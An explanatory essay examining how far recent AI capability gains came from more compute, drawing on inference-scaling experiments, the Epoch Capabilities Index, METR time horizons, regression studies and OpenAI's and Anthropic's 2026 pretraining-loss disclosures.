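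Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as models' working time increased from 4 hours to 12 on EdgeBench and as they went from using 40% to 100% of their allowance on AutoLab. Each score is a model's best so far, so it could only rise or stay flat, and the average rose in every category during every recorded interval. On an average task, 83% of the models improved during the first interval, but only 48% did during the last. On system optimisation, three of the models had made at least 91% of their measured gains by the time they had used 60% of their allowance, while GLM 5.2 had made only about 72%. In formal mathematics, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, but the gap between them then widened.

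More time therefore improved results on average but often didn't help a particular model on a particular task. The team designed a rule that stops a run when its likely gains no longer justify continuing. When they replayed the recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. The study doesn't test Tillman's distinction, since nobody outside the companies knows how long these models worked on each task during training.

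### What a hundredfold increase costs

The average gain in that study works out at roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase in time, if the trend continued that far. The same rate makes a convenient example. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test at a cost of 10 cents per question, and every tenfold increase in inference compute adds 15 points:

score = 40 + 15 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute ÷ starting compute)

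| Compute per question | Score | Cost per question | Cost of a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | $0.10 | $100,000 |
| 10 times | 55% | $1 | $1 million |
| 100 times | 70% | $10 | $10 million |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the score by 30 points. Over a million questions, the first tenfold increase costs an extra $900,000 and produces 150,000 more right answers, at $6 each. The next tenfold increase also produces 150,000 more, but at $60 each. Each additional point requires about 17% more compute than the one before. The formula must fail eventually, because four more tenfold increases would take the score to 130%.

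Suppose the developer could get the same 30 points by spending $50 million more on training, with no change in the cost of answering. Longer reasoning would be cheaper for up to about 5 million questions. Beyond that, the extra training would be cheaper, and each further question would add $9.90 to the saving. A popular model answers far more questions than that, so its developer has a strong reason to prefer gains from training when they are available. The saving is smaller if the extra training produces a larger model, which costs more to run.

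Users don't have to pay for long reasoning on every question, however. DeepSeek's model learned to write less on easy problems, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some of them. The results of expensive reasoning can also be reused. Guo and colleagues used their large model's reasoning to train smaller ones, which then reasoned much better than before and cost less per question than the large one. And if finding a faster algorithm or a proof takes $10,000 of compute, people can use the result without paying for the search again.

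## Statistical comparisons of released models

Experiments that vary only compute have used systems far smaller than the largest ones, so most evidence about the largest systems comes from comparing released models, which different companies built in different years by different methods. These comparisons show fairly well how fast capability has risen, but much less clearly how much of the rise came from compute.

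### Putting many tests on one scale

Most tests are informative for only a year or two. At first every model scores close to zero, and soon afterwards the best ones score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join these short-lived tests into one long scale, which Epoch AI now uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

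score = σ(α(C − D))

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, models that are one, two, three and four units more capable score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%.

The only data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, because a third model that took both tests can connect them. The fit used neither release dates nor training compute, so it did not assume that capability rises with compute.

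Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Ten points should in theory represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but only if the logistic curve has the right shape for every test. A different curve might fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others.

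A single capability score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Companies can also tune their models for well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

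### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. METR timed them on software tasks, with an eight-hour limit and extra pay for speed or success, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length (emptysqua.re, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*). Each model then tries every task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of task length (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

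The table lists horizons from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, alongside ECI scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | about 6 hours |

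Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score, 154, at the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead by September 2026. On METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. A preview of Mythos then reached about 16 hours, which set off what Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues was a misplaced panic.

The newest horizons are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving too few failures to locate the 50% point. METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some capabilities still rise exponentially on the new collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot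 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own contacts. These objections are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an engineer's job, but they matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty in the human times. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However,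 METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could distort the doubling time.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR originally estimated, from models released up to early 2025, that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The two doublings between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 took six months in total. The faster pace could be partly chance, because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide.

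Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which rises to infinity at a particular date.

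A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early models only, measured the errors mainly on models from the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also tried several ways of choosing the data. In one, it filled in a value for every day between releases, because companies now release models more often and frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress.

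On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so the results could reflect either a single change of pace or a pace that is still increasing. The three measures overlap, because some of the mathematics tests also count towards the ECI.

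Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

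The measures that show faster progress all lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. METR's November update gives some support for this, since models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

The timing of the acceleration doesn't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April. But when they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time, so the month of the break is weak evidence about the cause.

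Part of METR's trend may come from the choice of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and o1. Correcting for this would make progress before reasoning models look slower, which if anything strengthens the case that these models sped up progress.

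Progress may have accelerated again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a METR investigation found capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate uses unreleased models. The released models alone fit a single large jump at Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged trend, about as well as they fit an acceleration.

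Reasoning models combine more reinforcement learning, more compute per question and new training methods, which all arrived within a few months. The acceleration is what one would expect if extra compute for reinforcement learning and for each question brings large gains, but it doesn't show how much the same compute would have achieved with the old methods.

### How much of the gain came from compute

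Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to divide the credit statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. After adjusting the scores for guessing, they fitted this regression:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) + period + developer + remainder

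Here y is the share of correct answers, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, such as published methods. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder captures whatever was specific to one model.

Ten times the compute multiplied the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2 (a log-odds increase of 0.79), which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Between the first and last periods, improvements in methods that spread through the industry had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient developers, did as well with a given amount of compute as small developers would have done with about 60 times as much.

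At the frontier, compute outweighed everything else. The best model of the earliest period was Llama 2 70B, with 30%, and the best of the last was GPT-4.5, with 85%. By the regression's accounting, compute explains 77% of the older model's performance and 88% of the newer one's. The improvement between them was 2.5 in log-odds, and it breaks down like this:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
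| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

The entries add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, and GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicted for an OpenAI model of its size.

These numbers depend on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't published, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That looks high, given that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup>. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate and the rest of the regression stays the same, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to 2.1, or about 85% of the gain. When Mertens and colleagues excluded the models whose compute estimates came from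 the same source, compute remained the main driver.

The value of β is a bigger problem. For the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, compute explains about 70% of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, or about half if the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is also ten times too high. So it is fair to say that compute explains most of the frontier gain, but 88% is far too precise. The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had good figures for the compute they use when generating answers. When ten of them were included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

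The results for small models are very different. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell fifty-fold, from 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10<sup>21.4</sup> for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared methods and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold.

Some of that efficiency depends on larger models having been trained first. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models", whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, as part of a developer's technique. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a much larger model and retraining what was left, so Minitron's own FLOP count omits most of the compute used to produce it.

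### Why the split is so uncertain

Newer models use more compute, more data and better methods, all at the same time. Suppose each year's best model uses five times as much compute as the last and scores ten points higher. The extra compute might account for all ten points, or for only four, with better methods accounting for the other six. The best models' compute and scores fit both explanations equally well.

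Models that depart from the trend can help separate the effects of compute and new methods. A small model from 2025 shows what new methods achieve without much compute, and a large one from 2023 shows what compute achieves without the newer methods. The main strength of Mertens and colleagues' sample is that it contains many small models. But this means that small models largely determine β, and the calculation for GPT-4.5 applies it to a model thousands of times larger than most of them. The developer term removes only advantages that last throughout the period. If a company hired better engineers and bought more chips in the same year, the estimated effect of compute may include the engineers' contribution.

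Ho and colleagues tried a different approach. Meta released its Llama models in families, whose members differ in size but share the same methods and data. Within a family, the rise in capability with compute gives a slope, k. Assuming that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

holds for all models with the same k, any rise in b over time comes from better methods or data. For frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. Since k averaged 0.168, developers needed about e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6 times less compute each year to reach the same capability.

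The possible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The original Llama family gives a factor of 5 a year and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. A smaller k means that less of the progress came from compute and more from methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

The study by Mertens and colleagues is just as sensitive. Its main regression gives a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods over roughly a year and a half, but the coefficients for the 61 large models give a gain of 10<sup>0.799/0.467</sup>, or about 50-fold. Neither study allows for methods whose advantage grows with scale. If there are such methods, even a correct average would be misleading for frontier models.

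Compute has a smaller role in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 units of that. That leaves about 45% for compute, compared with 56% in the productivity experiment described earlier and between half and all of the gain for Mertens and colleagues. Ho and colleagues count only training compute, so their figure for methods includes any benefit from longer thinking. Compute's share is large in all the central estimates, but none of the studies can exclude a much smaller one.

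Zhang and colleagues estimated how well a developer could expect to do with a given amount of pretraining compute, using the score that only 2% of released models exceed at that amount. They did not try to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA. They then used each period's models to predict this score for the next period, up to March 2025.

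On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the limits hardly moved. The share of newer models below the predicted line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. During those months, developers needed more pretraining compute to exceed the existing limits on these tests, while the limit on mathematics kept rising without additional pretraining compute.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a similar result. Its period term is 0.70 for late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for mid-2024 to early 2025, so all the measured progress in shared methods came before mid-2024. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies draw most of their models from the same public leaderboard. Nearly all of those models are open-weight and don't use long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training could lift the limits, and o1's results on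 GPQA had already suggested this.

### The case for diminishing returns

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, used MMLU-Pro to argue that larger training runs have nearly stopped producing gains. He drew an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute that reaches 90% at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and levels off near 95%. Along this curve, ten times more compute corresponds to a gain of about 12 points at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 3 points at 10<sup>26</sup> and less than 1 beyond 10<sup>27</sup>. He uses 90% on this exam as a stand-in for AGI and concludes that scale alone won't lead to AGI.

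Shukla anchored the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, so its shape comes almost entirely from his assumptions. One of these assumptions appears to be mistaken. He uses 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their formula it is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about half that, which would spread the approach to the ceiling over about twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

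A score that can't exceed 100% also has to flatten, even when compute is as useful as ever. The next table starts from a score of 30% and applies the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2.

| Compute | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 30% | 70% |
| 10 times | 49% | 51% |
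| 100 times | 68% | 32% |
| 1,000 times | 82% | 18% |
| 10,000 times | 91% | 9% |
| 100,000 times | 96% | 4% |

The last tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, compared with 19 for the first, but it removes more than half of the remaining errors, whereas the first removed only about a quarter. Point gains can shrink because scores are near the maximum, so showing that returns are diminishing requires evidence that this ceiling can't explain.

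Scores on harder tests often keep rising after scores on easier ones flatten. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. Later that year Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This refutes the idea that capability had stopped improving, but not the narrower idea that larger training runs had stopped helping, because the scores don't show how Anthropic achieved the improvement.

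Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes a different argument against scaling. She argues that small models beat much larger ones too often for size to be what matters most. The ECI contains many such cases. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scores 117, while Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, scores 111.

The difference in size, however, overstates the difference in compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so training Falcon took only about five times as much compute. The smaller model was also trained with a newer method. The comparison shows that methods improved a great deal in seven months, as the regressions also show, but a developer with the newer method could still have gained by applying it to a larger model. Meta did so with Llama 3 70B, which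 scores 119.

Comparisons within a model family are a better test of Hooker's conclusion, and they give it some support. Llama 2 rises from 94 to 114 on the ECI between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 rises from 115 to 128 between 8 billion and 405 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is 19 points in the older family but only about 7 in the newer one. The ECI has no maximum, so a ceiling on the index can't explain the difference. However, the scores of the weakest models are very imprecise (the interval for the smallest Llama 2 is 68 to 103), and two families are far too few to establish a trend.

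Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement on METR's tasks came not from scale but from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. That is plausible for products like Claude Code. But METR's original procedure gave most models the same supporting software, so better tools can't explain most of the earlier trend, though models may have learned to use those tools better. Marcus also notes that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, even though its time horizon caused alarm.

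### The same progress on two measures

Ho and colleagues found a simple formula connecting the ECI's underlying capability scale with METR's horizon:

horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours, close to METR's own results. A gain of about one unit in capability therefore corresponds to a 48-fold increase in horizon. When capability rises linearly, the horizon rises exponentially, and a chart of either can accurately represent the same models.

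Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out how the choice of measure affects whether greater spending on training gives a lasting lead. They compared a developer whose spending on training grows every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, but the first one's effective compute grows faster. If the measure has a maximum, the gap between their models must eventually shrink to nothing, because both approach the same limit. If it has no maximum, the gap can last forever or widen. They proved that, for measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log(log(compute)).

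They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. As the success rate nears 100%, this engineer will find less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and can keep benefiting from larger models indefinitely.

An engineer might care about the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy, which is less than one percentage point but a tenfold cut in errors. Fogelson and colleagues estimate how much compute such cuts require. If an answer has T tokens that must all be right, and L is the reducible loss per token, the chance of a fully correct answer is e<sup>−LT</sup>. When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore about L × T, so halving it requires halving the loss. That takes about 90 times as much compute with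 the scaling exponents Hoffmann and colleagues originally published, or about 50 times as much with the corrected ones.

Released models suggest that added compute reduces errors much more than the formula predicts. Near the top of MMLU-Pro, the main slope found by Mertens and colleagues implies that halving errors takes about 8 times the compute, and the slope for large models implies about 30 times. Some of the difference from the formula may come from its unrealistic assumption that a single wrong token ruins an answer. The rest may come from confounding, since developers who spent more on compute also tended to have better data and better later training. In that case, a developer who increased only compute would gain less than these comparisons suggest.

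## What laboratories' internal figures show

Outsiders have had to guess how much compute went into the leading models, and they can't test most of the base models these were built from. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of the missing numbers.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post that gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test data is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose loss on this code because it is the measure OpenAI now relies on most to judge its pretraining.

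Perplexity expresses the same measurement in a more intuitive form:

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The table converts two of Pachocki's values and adds two later ones from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' figures.

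| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Over a line of code 20 tokens long, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual line about 20 times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki links these small drops in loss to large changes in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the models began to produce groundbreaking results once the company switched to one with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. That range includes a perplexity of exactly 2, but that value has no special mathematical significance.

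The blogger thezvi accepts the account of the mathematics results but doubts that it establishes a cause, since everything about the models improves over time. Du and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that some abilities appear at a particular loss, because all their models were trained on the same text. However, their tests were much easier.

Pachocki acknowledges that companies' losses are hard to compare because each company uses different data, and that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Loss also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

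Because that floor is unknown, it is very hard to estimate compute from loss. Suppose the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its corrected exponents, also applied to OpenAI's code. Reducing the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then take about 2.6 times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, 12 times as much if it were 0.5, and 105 times as much if it were 0.65. Even if the floor were known, it would be unclear how much of the increase came from better methods and how much from more physical compute.

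### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki had proposed using loss to help set common limits on development. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

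His evidence is a set of models with nearly equal losses and very different capability scores. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index (ECI), which covers about 300 models and adds many of the company's internal tests. They are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
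| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The Claude models' much lower losses therefore don't mean that they predict text better.

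Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. The near-equal losses fit Kourabi and Patel's account that OpenAI built both reasoning models on GPT-4o's base. If that account is right, nearly all of the gain must have come from later training and longer reasoning. Both use compute, but OpenAI presumably also improved its methods and training tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from compute.

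Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over Claude 3.5 without long reasoning, and Claude 3.7, a reasoning model, gained another 7.6.

Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and the main known difference between them is GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, but the same figures are also evidence that more pretraining still helped.

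thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. But those models score 126 and 152 on the public ECI.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, with no comparable acceleration in the ECI. Pachocki expects small drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches its floor. If that were already happening, the ECI should have sped up even more than the loss did, unless its tests don't measure the new abilities.

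### GPT-4.5 and the pause in pretraining

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4o. Many people still took it as confirmation that scaling had stopped working, because o1 had come out two months earlier and scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4.5 with a weaker base model.

GPT-4.5 also seems to have disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes the company thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 scores four points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on Kaplan's scale, so a model can be more capable overall and still be worse at work that many customers pay for.

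Each GPT generation before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. Another hundredfold increase would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models.

You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 of the specialised chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would probably have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Releasing a model every two years with a hundred times more compute than the last requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. Releasing one every three years requires capacity to grow a little under fivefold each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

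Meanwhile, reinforcement learning was producing comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost, so a developer with limited chips had good reason to use them for that, even if a larger pretraining run would also have worked. xAI's experience supported that choice. It pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but the result wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers blamed weaker methods.

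Large models were also hard to serve. They run efficiently only on groups of chips with a lot of closely connected memory, and OpenAI had too few of Nvidia's 72-chip systems to offer a very large model to all its users. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, therefore expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until mid to late 2026. He also pointed to a huge build-out of Google's Ironwood chips in 2026, which would let Google and Anthropic serve larger models. The difficulty of serving large models could also explain OpenAI's flat curve. If the company was making its models smaller and cheaper to run, better pretraining methods could have kept the loss steady instead of lowering it.

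These constraints were temporary. New data centres opened, and reinforcement learning grew until its cost approached that of pretraining, so its price advantage shrank. OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI automating the work, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The drop shows that pretraining was producing better base models again. But Pachocki doesn't say how much of it came from research and how much from compute, so we can't infer how much larger the runs had become.

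### Doubts about the shape of the curve

Toby Ord suspects that the curve's long flat stretch and sudden fall are an artefact of the measurement. thezvi, who reports this concern, doubts it but thinks it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may distort the curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than the curve shows. This could explain some of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

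Testing on company code could affect the later part of the curve. A model trained on more code will do better on this test without necessarily improving at other kinds of text. And if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the snapshot, it might be unusually easy for later models trained on similar code to predict.

Microsoft has partly checked these figures. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same data and got a loss of 0.819, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. MAI-2 Base also did much better than GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876, so the lower losses can't all be due to something peculiar to OpenAI's training. However, MAI-2 Base didn't reach the 0.76 of the newest models, and few other companies could repeat the test.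 Suleyman suggests that they report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Anthropic's curve is a more independent check, because the company used its own data. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and was still 0.279 in February 2025. It fell to 0.250 by April 2026, with Mythos Preview, and to 0.225 by November, with an unreleased model. From April to November it fell by about 0.0036 a month, twice the average rate of the previous three years. The end of the curve is probably a little too steep, because the last three points are unreleased models, while the earlier ones are plotted by release date.

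Both companies' curves therefore have a flat period followed by a faster fall, which makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is an artefact. But the acceleration at Anthropic is much smaller than the one METR calculated for OpenAI, so Ord could still be right that OpenAI's test exaggerates the acceleration.

### Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling-law study, disclosed on the day of Kaplan's reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These included some models that pushed the frontier, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, which links to McCandlish's clarification, that the count includes reinforcement learning.

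Outside estimates had been much higher. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the Claude Opus 4 models. In a reply to backslashN, he now suggests that Anthropic used half as many chips as he had assumed, and a more precise number format that halves each chip's speed. Together these changes cut his estimate to a quarter of the original.

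In early 2025, after an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, Anthropic told the article's author that the model would not count as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). The company added that future models would be much bigger. Many of them may have been, but most of those released in 2026 still used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

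"Most" allows for important exceptions. Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He also guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic still thinks much larger runs are worth the money.

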